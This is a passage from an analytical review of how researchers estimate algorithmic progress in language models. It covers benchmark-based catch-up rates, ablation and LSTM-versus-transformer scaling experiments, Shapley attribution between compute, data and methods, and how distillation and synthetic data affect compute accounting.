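Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher and a co-author of the Rosetta Stone paper, argued that two models accounted for most of the result: Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3. Shah thought their developers had used large amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. If so, a later model could match them with far less compute just by using methods that other companies already had. Shah proposed reporting one rate for catching up with Grok or Llama and another for catching up with GPT, Claude or Gemini.

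Scher reran the analysis without the two models. The median stayed at 16, and the weighted average fell from 57 to 44. Shah accepted that the original claim was wrong, but still thought the drop in the average was large for removing two models.

Shah's more general objection was that the results varied too much with choices that shouldn't matter, and the evidence supports this. The method selects the model with the lowest compute at every step, so it also selects models with underestimated compute. Two such errors led to an estimate of about 200 times a year in an early version of the analysis. The data also contain few weak models from before 2023, so GPT-4 became the starting point for the four lowest scores, although models trained with less compute had probably already reached some of them. Starting from a model that used more compute than necessary makes the later fall in compute look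 steeper.

Comparing two models from the same company provides a cleaner check. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. About seven and a half months later, Qwen3-30B-A3B surpassed it with 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP of training compute, an elevenfold reduction that corresponds to about a 47-fold reduction per year. But the newer model is a reasoning model and generated about seven times as many tokens on the same tests, so the extra compute needed to run it offsets some of the saving in training.

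Scher and Shah disagreed less than their argument suggests. Scher's central forecast was that the compute needed to reach one high benchmark score would fall 20-fold between September 2025 and September 2026, while Shah's was a fall of about 13-fold. Shah agreed that 3 times a year is too low an estimate for catch-up progress, but maintained that benchmark scores exaggerate that progress.

### Gains from post-training

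Scores reflect everything a developer did to a model, but the compute figures in these studies mostly cover pre-training. Scher thinks this matters little, because post-training probably used less than a tenth as much compute as pre-training for most of the models. Grok 4 and GPT-5 are exceptions. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model. GPT-5 was released less than six months after GPT-4.5, and its capability was still 0.56 units higher on the Rosetta Stone scale. At the average k of 0.168, a developer with unchanged methods would have needed about 28 times as much compute to achieve that gain.

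Before reasoning models arrived, researchers already knew that changes after pre-training could be valuable. Davidson and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, surveyed techniques such as teaching a model to use tools or having it choose the best of several answers. They expressed each improvement as a compute-equivalent gain, the increase in training compute that would improve performance by the same amount. Most gains were more than fivefold and some more than twentyfold, usually for less than 1 percent of the original training cost. The gains applied to particular tasks, so multiplying them together would not give a reliable overall rate.

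In *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI conclude that reasoning training was as large an improvement as the transformer on at least some benchmarks. They estimate that it cut the pre-training compute needed by a factor of roughly 10, close to the transformer's factor of 7.2. The benefit varies by task because working through a problem at length helps much more with mathematics than with recalling a fact.

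Epoch AI reports that the highest score on its Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models.

A yearly rate describes a one-time gain like this poorly. If developers discover a single tenfold improvement, it multiplies the estimated yearly rate by about 3.2 if the estimate covers two years, but by only about 1.3 if it covers ten. MIRI's data cover less than three years and include the arrival of reasoning models, while the 2024 study covers more than a decade and ends before they arrived. Some of the gap between their rates is therefore to be expected even if the underlying pace of discovery never changed. Extrapolating the faster rate assumes that developers will keep finding improvements as large as reasoning.

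### Training for the test

Epoch AI acknowledges that tuning models to popular benchmarks can inflate the ECI, and mentions some evidence that developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, do this more aggressively. This is a problem for studies of algorithmic progress, which depend heavily on open-weight models because companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic rarely disclose their training compute.

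Ho and colleagues tested for the problem by estimating each model's capability twice, using benchmarks from 2024 or later. One estimate used nine "optimized-for" benchmarks, on which at least one of eight large developers had reported a score. The other used ten benchmarks on which none of them had. The estimates from the optimized-for benchmarks were 0.12 units higher. Random divisions of the benchmarks often produced differences nearly as large, with an average p-value of 0.22, so the result could be due to chance.

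This is some evidence against gross cheating, but the test is weak because reporting a benchmark score is only a rough sign that a developer trained for that benchmark. A developer that trains its models heavily on competition mathematics will also improve their scores on mathematics benchmarks it never mentions. And 0.12 units is not negligible, since at the average k it corresponds to about a doubling of training compute.

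Score inflation raises the estimated rate only if it grows over time; if every model's score were too high by the same amount, the rate would stay the same. If the whole 0.12 had arisen in a single year, about half of a sixfold gain would be spurious, leaving a true rate of about 3. Shah suspects that the inflation does grow, because later models are more likely to have been tuned to the tests and more of the questions have leaked into training data by the time developers train them.

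High benchmark scores also don't guarantee that a model will do good work. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own staff's jobs. None of them, not even the two with the highest ECI, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

### Capability has no natural unit

If one model beats another on most tests, it is probably more capable, but even honest scores don't measure how much more. Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as a rise from 140 to 150. That equality comes from the researchers' choice of the curve σ.

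Under the S-shaped curve, going from 80 to 90 percent on a benchmark takes twice as large a gain in capability as going from 50 to 60 percent. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that stops at 0 and 100 percent, which makes the two steps equal. The curve accounted for 86.4 percent of the variation in scores and the line for 86.8 percent, too small a difference to show which spacing is right.

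METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, judged by how long the task takes a skilled person. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon. The same series of models therefore shows linear growth on the ECI and exponential growth in time horizon, so people who disagree about whether AI capability is growing steadily or explosively may be looking at the same results.

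The tests also change. Benchmark designers want to tell current models apart, so they write questions that those models sometimes get right. Many recent benchmarks involve mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which developers have also been training for. Adding these tests to the index gives more weight to the skills that are improving fastest. Ho and colleagues found that the best models began improving nearly twice as fast around April 2024, going from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. Progress may have sped up, but a change in the mix of tests could explain some of the increase. Their method also detected an acceleration in 38 percent of simulations that had none.

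These doubts affect some estimates more than others. The main method of Ho and colleagues assumes that multiplying compute by a given factor adds the same number of units anywhere on the scale, so stretching one part of the scale would change k and therefore the estimated rate. Scher's method is cruder but sounder in this respect, because it uses only whether a model reached a certain score, which stretching the scale wouldn't change. It still depends on the choice of benchmarks, because a different mix can change which models reach that level.

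## Experiments that rerun old and new methods

Most of the estimates for language models so far come from models that developers chose to build, which usually differ in several ways at once. In an experiment, researchers can change the design and hold the rest fixed. They train an old design and a new one on the same text at several compute budgets, and see how much compute each needs to reach the same loss. Because they set the budgets themselves, they avoid the selection bias that Whitfill described. However, an experiment covers only the innovations that researchers decide to test, at a scale they have enough compute to run.

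In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) ran the most detailed experiments of this kind on language models, to find which innovations made up the 22,000-fold saving that Ho and colleagues had extrapolated from historical data. At small scale they could account for less than a tenfold saving. They argue that most of the rest came from two innovations that save more in larger training runs. They have revised the paper since its first version in November 2025, so some articles quote older, somewhat different figures.

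### Removing one improvement at a time

In an ablation experiment, researchers replace one part of a working system and measure how much worse it performs. Gundlach and colleagues took a modern transformer with only 3.6 million parameters and swapped single components for older ones. They retuned the learning rate (the size of the steps training takes when adjusting the parameters) for each version and compared how much compute the versions needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all of them could reach.

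| Newer component | Older component | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalising the numbers before each layer | Normalising them after each layer | 1.87 |
| AdamW, a rule for updating parameters | SGD, a simpler rule | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding of word positions | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU activation function | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm, a simpler normalisation formula | LayerNorm | 1.09 |
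| Newer learning-rate schedules | Older schedules | under 1.05 |

None of these changes saved as much as half the compute, and together they saved less than the table suggests. Gundlach and colleagues built a "Retro" transformer with the older activation function, normalisation, position encoding and learning-rate schedule. If the separate gains multiplied, the modern version would need 3.55 times less compute than the Retro one, but the measured gain was only 1.33 times.

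Gundlach and colleagues found a similar shortfall when they started from an LSTM, a network that reads text one token at a time and dominated language modelling before the transformer. Multiplying the gains from the individual steps between the LSTM and the modern transformer gives a 21.7-fold gain, but the measured gain was 7.9-fold. They compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The old engine would run worse than it did in the Model T because the other parts don't suit it, so the swap exaggerates how much better the modern engine is.

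The two shortfalls largely overlap, since both comparisons include the same four changes. Their size also depends on how the gains are estimated. Gundlach and colleagues found gains of 1.33 and 7.9 by fitting lines to many training runs, but 2.7 and 5.9 by comparing individual training curves, and 2.7 is not far below the predicted 3.55. Multiplying separate gains seems to overstate the total, but it's unclear by how much.

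Some innovations are hard to test in such small models, so Gundlach and colleagues took estimates for them from other research. They used a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts designs (in which each token passes through only part of the model), about 3 for better data, and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplying these three factors by 7.9 gives about 76, and 22,000 is still roughly 290 times larger.

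### Savings that grow with compute

To see whether the gap between old and new designs changes with scale, Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million. All of them learned from the same collection of web text. The best runs at each level of compute C closely followed a power law:

L − 1.9 = A / C^α

The 1.9 is the estimated floor of the loss, E, for this text. The exponent α determines how quickly the rest of the loss shrinks as compute grows. It was 0.093 for the modern transformer, 0.089 for the Retro transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM.

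If both axes of a graph are logarithmic, each power law is a straight line with slope −α. Two parallel lines are the same horizontal distance apart everywhere, which means the better design saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. If the slopes differ, the saving changes with scale. Setting the two losses equal gives the compute an LSTM needs to match a transformer trained with C:

C_LSTM / C = K × C^(α_T/α_L − 1)

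K is a constant, and α_T and α_L are the exponents of the transformer and the LSTM. With the measured exponents, C is raised to a power of about 0.39, so every tenfold increase in the transformer's compute multiplies the gap by about 2.4. If the exponents were equal, the power would be zero and the gap would be the same at every level of compute.

The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach a loss 3.4 above the floor, and 29 times as much to reach a loss 2.5 above it. Both ratios come from the fitted lines, and the second seems to extrapolate slightly beyond the data. According to the fit, an LSTM would need around 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to reach the lower loss, but the largest LSTM run used only about 10¹⁷ FLOP by the 6 × N × D rule.

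The modern and Retro transformers have nearly the same slope, so Gundlach and colleagues treat the improvements made since 2017 as independent of scale. They also found little difference in slope between AdamW and SGD.

Gundlach and colleagues classify one more innovation as scale-dependent, the switch to the Chinchilla scaling law. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues had recommended putting most additional compute into larger models, with the number of parameters growing as C^0.73 and the number of tokens only as C^0.27, where C is compute. Under the Chinchilla scaling law, the two should grow at about the same rate. Gundlach and colleagues assumed that the Chinchilla formula is correct and calculated how much compute Kaplan's proportions waste, without training any models to measure the gain. The calculated gain is a factor of about 1.2 at 10²⁰ FLOP, 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² and 7 at 10²³.

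They acknowledge that they often don't know what proportions of parameters and training tokens developers really used, and GPT-3 shows why that matters. For GPT-3's training compute, Kaplan's rule gives about 510 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, nearly three times as many parameters as GPT-3 had and a third as many tokens. Kaplan's proportions would have required 11 times as much compute as necessary, while GPT-3's actual proportions required about 3 times as much.

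### The extrapolation to 2023

Gundlach and colleagues then extended their lines to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for the compute of notable models in 2023.

| Source of the gain | Compute-equivalent gain in 2023 | Share of the logarithmic gain |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to a transformer with Kaplan's proportions | 352 | 72% |
| From Kaplan's to Chinchilla's proportions | 3.7 | 16% |
| Scale-independent changes, including mixture-of-experts | 2.6 | 12% |
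| Total | about 3,360 | 100% |

The gains multiply, so the shares are based on their logarithms, which add. On this measure the two scale-dependent innovations account for 88 percent of the total. If developers didn't follow Kaplan's rule closely, some credit should move from the second row to the first, but the two would still account for 88 percent. This is because the 352 is the transformer's gain divided by the 3.7, so the product of the two figures stays the same.

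The total gain is 3,360-fold, or about 2.1 times a year from 2012 to 2023, which is 6.5 times smaller than the estimate by Ho and colleagues. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, better tokenisation, many small untested innovations or an error in the exponents could explain the difference. Ho's article in Epoch AI's newsletter quotes a total of over 20,000-fold from the first version of the paper, which extended the same kind of calculation to about 10²³ FLOP.

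Developers with little compute gained far less from the same inventions. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10¹⁶ FLOP, algorithmic progress reduced the compute needed by a factor of only about 20, less than the 32-fold improvement that Moore's law would give over a decade.

### One series of models, two rates of progress

Suppose a company trains a mixture-of-experts transformer every year with more compute but the same design. Measured against an LSTM, its methods appear to improve every year, because the LSTM falls further behind as compute grows. If compute grows 4.1-fold a year, the usual estimate for notable models, the exponents above imply that the gap widens by about 70 percent a year. Gundlach and colleagues calculate 63 percent. Measured against an ordinary transformer, in which every token passes through the whole model, these models have a constant twofold advantage, so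 their yearly improvement is zero.

Both rates are correct. They describe the same models and differ only in the reference algorithm, the older method used for comparison. A rate of algorithmic progress therefore has a definite value only if one names the reference algorithm and says how much compute is available each year. A forecaster who measures progress against the LSTM could correctly predict a large gain every year while developers get no improvement over the models they already have.

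The zero in this example comes from Gundlach and colleagues' assumption that the advantage of mixture-of-experts is 2 at every scale. They based that figure on other studies and didn't measure how the advantage changes with scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) argues that it grows, and cites two studies, one estimating a gain of 7 at 10²² FLOP and the other a gain of 20 at 10²⁰ FLOP. These estimates hardly agree, but if either is right, progress measured against the ordinary transformer would not be zero, and the total would depend on scale even more than Gundlach and colleagues claim. The choice of reference algorithm would still change the rate.

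### How much depends on the slope of the LSTM

These experiments give fairly good evidence that transformers gain more from scale than the LSTMs tested, but much weaker evidence for the 352-fold figure. The largest model had 29 million parameters, about a six-thousandth as many as GPT-3, and the lines extend about five orders of magnitude in compute beyond the LSTM runs. The gap grows by a factor of 2.4 for every tenfold increase in compute, so extending the lines that far multiplies it by roughly 80.

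Gundlach and colleagues tested the result's sensitivity by changing the difference between the two exponents by 25 percent up and down. When they kept the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, or about 1.8 to 2.6 times a year over 11 years. The two scale-dependent innovations still accounted for most of the gain. The statistical error in each exponent is at most 0.001, much less than the 25 percent change, so the main risk is that the experiment measured the wrong slope, for instance because the LSTMs were badly tuned.

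Gundlach and colleagues accept that a more thorough search for good settings might improve the LSTM's scaling. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers, but the team found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. To try to make the comparison fair, they tuned the learning rate separately for each type of network at 11 sizes, chose one layer over two because it worked better, and removed dropout because the LSTM did better without it. They also mention SGD, which researchers long considered much worse than Adam for training transformers until a 2025 study nearly closed the gap with better settings.

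The choice of an old LSTM design also matters. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) compares transformers with xLSTM, a later redesign of the LSTM, in training runs of 6 × 10¹⁸ to 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The exponents are almost the same, 0.047 to 0.050 for the transformer and 0.046 to 0.047 for xLSTM, so the transformer's advantage over xLSTM would barely grow with compute. This suggests that the 352-fold gain partly reflects weaknesses in one old design that researchers later fixed, and might have fixed earlier if the transformer hadn't replaced it. It doesn't refute the historical claim, because nobody had xLSTM in 2017.

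Earlier findings on whether architecture changes the slope of scaling are mixed. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Droppo and Elibol that found steeper scaling for transformers than for LSTMs in speech models, and two other studies that found little difference in slope between architectures.

The experiments leave out post-training and improvements in training data. Better data could change the slope of the loss curve as well as its level, and Patel and Han argue in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026) that data has been the main source of recent gains. Gundlach and colleagues also cover innovations only up to 2023, before reasoning models appeared.

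### Independent and larger tests

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, had already proposed the distinction between innovations that help at every scale and those that mainly help large models. They estimated the transformer's gain from the machine-translation results in the paper that introduced it. The best earlier English-to-French system had used 7.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and a small transformer matched it with 3.3 × 10¹⁸. A similar comparison for a larger transformer gave a gain of about 50-fold, so Sanderson and colleagues put the gain at 20- to 50-fold.

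Gundlach and colleagues' lines give about 77 at 2017 levels of compute. The lower figure could mean their lines are too steep. It could also reflect the different task, or the fact that one of the rival translation systems was a convolutional network rather than an LSTM.

Sanderson and colleagues also ran their own experiments with transformers of about 50 million and 110 million parameters. They trained every version for 50,000 steps and compared how many steps each needed to reach the baseline's final loss.

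| Change | Expected type | Gain, 50 million parameters | Gain, 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | Independent of compute | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | Independent of compute | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both, plus a faster attention program | Independent of compute | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | Dependent on compute | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | Dependent on compute | 0.52 | 0.96 |

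These results only weakly support the categories, though Sanderson and colleagues take them as support. The innovations that should have been independent of compute lost much of their advantage when the model roughly doubled in size, and those that should have needed more compute never beat the baseline. The last two figures in the right-hand column also don't fit the paper's definition of the gain. In the larger model, both types of attention ended with a lower loss than the baseline, so they must have reached the baseline's final loss within the 50,000 steps, and their gains should be at least 1.

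As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a larger version of the LSTM comparison. The closest is a follow-up by a member of Gundlach's team, *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), which uses records from a public contest called the NanoGPT speedrun. Contestants try to train a model of about 124 million parameters to a fixed loss in the shortest time on eight H100 chips, and they publish the details of every record. The training text and model size stay nearly constant, which makes the effect of better methods easier than usual to isolate.

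The follow-up estimates from these records that compute requirements fell by a factor of about 1.6 a year between 2019 and 2026. The first version of the Gundlach paper implies almost the same rate for models trained with 10¹⁸ FLOP, but the match is partly a coincidence, because only the paper's figure includes the switch from LSTMs to transformers. For 2019 to 2023, the paper's experiments predict a total gain of 2.85 times, while the speedrun rate implies 6.77 times. The follow-up concludes that the paper probably missed some innovations, but also suggests that contestants may have tuned their methods to the contest. The contest only began in 2024, so the 6.77 figure is the average rate compounded over four years rather than a direct measurement.

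The speedrun does support one of the paper's claims at a larger scale. The contestants' improvements save about as much compute in a model with 1.5 billion parameters as in one with 124 million, or slightly less, which fits the finding that most individual improvements don't gain from scale. The speedrun can't test the claim about LSTMs, because the contest started from a transformer.

### How far to revise the older estimates

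Ho, whose own estimate is at stake, finds the argument for scale dependence persuasive but doesn't want to rely too much on one paper. In an article in Epoch AI's newsletter, Ho calls the extrapolation heroic and points out that scale dependence might itself change with scale. Ho would like to see similar experiments with more compute that also measure the effects of data and post-training. Scale dependence also doesn't explain well why models improved a great deal over the year before the article without much growth in training compute. Ho thinks better data is a more likely reason.

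Steven Byrnes, who acknowledges having no experience training language models, goes further in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). Byrnes accepts that the transformer was a major advance, but guesses that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 add up to less than a tenfold gain, or about 30 percent a year. This estimate excludes better data, reasoning training and techniques that let models handle longer texts, all of which Byrnes considers important.

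Byrnes thinks the eight-month halving time is mostly an artefact of the method. In a hypothetical case, developers adopt the transformer in 2018 and then change only the amount of compute. If the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew tenfold as models got larger, Byrnes argues, the statistical method would record a tenfold algorithmic improvement after 2018 even though the algorithms had not changed.

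It is less certain that the method would make that mistake. Ho and colleagues' data include models trained at similar dates with very different amounts of compute. If later models were no better than earlier ones with the same compute, a good fit should show that compute explains the improvement and that the calendar year has no effect. Ho and colleagues also found that changes in scaling exponents explained little of the progress. But compute and release date are correlated, which makes their effects hard to separate. Scale dependence probably inflates the estimate, but nobody has shown that it accounts for most of the estimated progress.

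Readers of the article objected that Gundlach and colleagues had tested only a few innovations. One reader listed more than a dozen others from recent Chinese models, including an optimiser called Muon that may be worth a factor of 2 by itself. Gundlach replied that the paper covers only the period up to the first half of 2023. That answers the criticism of the paper, but Byrnes's estimate runs to 2026, and the part of it that covers later innovations is little more than a guess.

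As a check, Byrnes looked at nanochat, a small open project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. Training it to match GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests costs $73, compared with about $43,000 to train GPT-2 in 2019. Byrnes suggests that this 600-fold fall in cost could combine factors of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from more efficient use of the chips and 8 from better data. Byrnes chose plausible values for these factors rather than measuring them separately, and other combinations that multiply to 600 would fit equally well.

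Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed in 2025 that better algorithms and more efficient use of hardware together gave about a 4-fold gain each year. Byrnes takes Amodei's account to imply a gain of at least 3,000-fold over seven years, finds that hard to believe, and suspects double counting. For example, if a company buys more chips, its engineers may have to do more work just to keep the chips as busy as before. Someone who counts that work as algorithmic progress and also counts the extra chips has counted part of the gain twice. Amodei also says companies find many separate improvements, and the ablation results suggest that multiplying such improvements overstates their combined effect. But Amodei can see companies' unpublished methods, which neither Byrnes nor Gundlach and colleagues can test.

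Progress wouldn't necessarily stop if compute stopped growing, even if most past gains depended on that growth. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that algorithmic progress has favoured large training runs, but suggests that developers may have found methods suited to large scale because they were scaling up. With a fixed amount of compute, they might have looked for methods that make better use of small training runs, as academic researchers already do to some extent. Experiments on the methods developers adopted can't show what they would have found if compute had been fixed.

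## Dividing the gains between compute, data and algorithms

Compute and methods improved together, and some of the resulting gain depended on both. Researchers need a rule for dividing that shared part between compute and methods.

In the SAT-solving experiment by Fichte and colleagues, the credit given to hardware and to algorithms depends on which is replaced first. Replacing both the 1999 computer and the old programs raised the average number of solved problems by 138. If the computer is replaced first, it adds 27 problems and the new programs then add 111. If the programs are replaced first, they add 41 and the new computer then adds 97. There is no reason to prefer one order over the other.

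The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, averages each factor's contribution over every possible order.

| Order | Credit to the computer | Credit to the programs |
|---|---|---|
| Computer first | 27 | 111 |
| Programs first | 97 | 41 |
| Average | 62 | 76 |

The computer gets 45 percent of the credit and the programs get 55 percent. With two factors, the rule credits each with the gain it achieves alone plus half of the gain that needs both, which here is 70 problems. The even split is a convention. Erdil and Besiroglu, who used the rule for image recognition, justify it by its mathematical properties, such as treating all factors symmetrically. With three factors, the rule averages over the six orders in which they can be added.

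### Shares for language and vision

Ho and colleagues applied the rule to their fitted model of progress in language modelling. They compared pairs of well-known models and calculated how much each factor lowered the predicted perplexity. They count growth in model size and data together as compute scaling, because training compute is roughly proportional to model size multiplied by the amount of data. The table gives sums of their figures for some of the pairs.

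| Earlier model | Later model | Compute scaling | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network (2012) | LSTM (2016) | 59% | 41% |
| Recurrent network (2012) | GPT-3 | 81% | 19% |
| LSTM (2016) | GPT-3 | 89% | 11% |
| Transformer (2018) | GPT-2 | 95% | 5% |
| Transformer (2018) | Gopher | 87% | 13% |

Across all the pairs, compute scaling accounts for 60 to 95 percent of the improvement and algorithms for 5 to 40 percent. These are shares of the improvement predicted by the fitted model, so they are also affected by the difficulty of separating the effect of compute from that of the calendar year in that model.

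Algorithms account for a smaller share of the gains in the later pairs. Ho and colleagues think this is because developers began spending much more on compute, not because they were discovering fewer methods. Their estimated rate of algorithmic progress didn't clearly fall after the transformer appeared.

Ho and colleagues also make a simpler calculation with effective compute. They estimate that between 2014 and 2023, physical training compute grew about a million-fold and better methods multiplied effective compute by another 22,000, for a total of 22 billion. They put the share of physical compute on a logarithmic scale at slightly under two-thirds, but their estimates give 58 percent. They base the million-fold figure on compute doubling every six months, which over nine years gives only about 260,000-fold growth and a share of 56 percent.

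The larger uncertainty is in the 22,000-fold estimate. Its interval runs from about 190-fold to 17 million-fold, so with physical compute fixed at a million-fold, compute's share could be between 45 and 72 percent.

Algorithms seem to have mattered more in image recognition than in language. According to Epoch AI's summary of Erdil and Besiroglu's results, roughly 45 percent of the progress in image recognition came from compute, 45 percent from algorithms and 10 percent from larger datasets. These shares vary widely depending on which models are compared. Algorithms account for an estimated 71 percent of the improvement from AlexNet to ResNeXt-101, but only 25 percent of the improvement from ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L, a later network trained on more images. As with language, algorithms contributed more in the early years and compute contributed more later.

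Erdil and Besiroglu count the number of training images separately from compute, while Ho and colleagues combine data and compute for language. If the compute and data shares for vision are also added together, scaling accounts for 29 to 75 percent of the improvement, still less than in language. Erdil and Besiroglu also repeated the calculation on a logarithmic scale of accuracy, and no share changed by more than three percentage points.

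### Better data or better algorithms

In the language study, the share for algorithms includes gains from better data, which the statistical model couldn't separate out.

Patel and Han tested model recipes and datasets separately in September 2026. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one openly published recipe and one public dataset, then trained models with different combinations of them. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo 2 and include changes to the architecture, optimiser and learning-rate schedule. The datasets run from OpenWebText, which has about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, which is much larger and more carefully filtered.

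They used compute budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP, looked for the best model size at each budget, and kept the tokenizer and maximum text length the same. They compared the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. They couldn't use loss because a model has a lower loss on text that resembles its training data.

At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newer data gave a 12.0-fold compute-equivalent gain, or 1.51 times a year, and the newer recipe gave a 3.7-fold gain, or 1.24 times a year.

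Patel and Han compared the 2019 recipe on 2019 data with the 2025 recipe on 2025 data and found a joint gain of 1.57 times a year. That compounds to only about 15 times over six years, whereas multiplying the two separate gains would give 44. So once a developer has the new data, the new recipe gives a further gain of only about 1.25 times, compared with 3.7 times on the old data.

This is compatible with another of their results, that the two kinds of improvement hardly interact. At 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, they could explain 88 percent of the variation in scores by giving each recipe and each dataset a fixed number of points and adding them up. The results are compatible because the same number of points can be worth very different amounts of compute. Suppose a new recipe always adds 3 points. If ten times as much compute adds 5 points on the old data, the recipe is worth a factor of 10^(3/5),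 or about 4. If ten times as much compute adds 15 points on the new data, the recipe is worth only 10^(3/15), or about 1.6. The compute gains from recipes and data can simply be multiplied together only if extra compute adds the same number of points for every combination of the two.

That probably doesn't explain the whole shortfall, because it would reduce 3.7 to 1.25 only if scores rose about six times as fast with compute on the new data as on the old. The other 12 percent of the variation could come from some real overlap between the improvements and also from noise, since Patel and Han trained each combination in that grid only once.

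The Shapley rule can also divide the joint gain. Data contributes a factor of 12.0 if it is counted first and about 4 if it is counted second, while the recipe contributes 3.7 if first and 1.25 if second. Averaging the logarithms over the two orders gives data a factor of 7.0 and the recipe 2.1, or 72 and 28 percent of the logarithmic gain.

This is good evidence that data mattered more in small training runs, but GPT-3 used about 30,000 times as much compute as the largest of these. Patel and Han expect filtering to matter less for large models, which have enough capacity to also learn from mediocre text. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a developer with a large budget has to reuse what remains many times. They also suspect that better recipes were valuable mainly because they made large runs possible, by keeping training stable and fitting it into the chips' memory. An experiment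 with small models would miss most of that benefit.

The result also depends on the test. The Pile, a dataset that includes medical papers, computer code and legal opinions, did much worse than the older OpenWebText, probably because OLMES has few questions on those subjects. A coding benchmark might have ranked them differently. Patel and Han also did only limited tuning of the training settings, and they didn't test synthetic data, reinforcement learning or text written by paid experts.

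Before this experiment, the case for data rested mostly on researchers' experience. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* credits the best version of the argument to Beren Millidge, who claimed in 2025 that much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress is really progress in data. Developers used to train on almost uncurated web pages but now use heavily processed and often synthetic text aimed at the tasks they care about. Millidge observes that Alibaba's Qwen3 has nearly the same architecture as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better. Companies that label data also earn about a billion dollars a year each, and Millidge believes most of that comes from large AI developers.

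The Qwen3 example is weaker than it looks, because Qwen3's dataset was larger as well as better, and training on more text takes more compute. Millidge admitted having little detailed evidence and suggested settling the question by training models with old and new recipes on both old and new data. Patel and Han later did essentially this at small scale.

Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues seem to leave less room for gains from data, but they don't contradict Patel and Han's 12-fold gain, because they measured loss on pre-training text and Patel and Han measured tasks. A reader argues in *I don’t think it helps support the idea that it’s data* that the first version of the Gundlach paper left only about a threefold gain unexplained over 11 years, which would seem to cap the contribution of data at a factor of three. The revised paper leaves a 6.5-fold gain unexplained. The same reader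 notes that better data probably helps more with tasks than with loss on pre-training text.

### Counting the larger model's compute

Distillation can make a small model seem to have taken less compute to train than it did, as with DistilBERT. Synthetic data generated by a larger model has the same effect, because researchers usually don't count the larger model's training compute, as Epoch AI notes.

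Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, count more than most. They used a model with 1.7 billion parameters to rewrite web pages as tutorials, tables, mathematical explanations or lists of questions and answers. They then trained a model with 22 billion parameters on a mixture containing 32 percent rewrites. Their formula for the total compute is

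C = 6ND + 4N_r × R × D

where N and N_r are the parameters of the new model and the rewriter, D is the number of training tokens and R is the fraction of them that are rewrites. The rewriter spends about 2N_r operations on each token it reads and another 2N_r on each token it writes. With these numbers, the rewriting adds less than 2 percent to the cost of training.

The new model used about 10²² FLOP in total and predicted text better than the rewriter on 10 of 16 sources. Roberts and colleagues describe this as matching or beating the rewriter with a tenth of its training compute. But their formula leaves out the compute used to train the rewriter, about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP. Including it raises the total twelvefold. If eleven projects of this size each counted an equal share of it, each project's total would double.

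Whether to count the compute used to train the larger model depends on what the figure is for. A developer that can download this rewriter for free is right to leave that compute out, but someone estimating how little compute the world could have used to reach this ability, starting without the rewriter, has to include it.

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) find in *Distillation Scaling Laws* that this choice can reverse the result. They trained teachers and students with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. Distillation is more efficient than ordinary training if the teacher already exists or will have other uses, as long as the student's own training stays below a certain amount of compute. If a developer has to train a teacher for a single student, ordinary training is the better choice.

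Papers differ in how much of the compute behind synthetic data they count. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) counts both training the text generator and running it, which together take 27 percent of the total compute for a model with 400 million parameters and 19 percent for one with 1.1 billion. *It's All Training* (2026) estimates that producing its final synthetic dataset took 4.4 × 10²¹ FLOP. Meta used 164 times as much to train Llama 3 8B. The estimate leaves out more than 81,000 calls to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose answers the team used to train its smaller generators.

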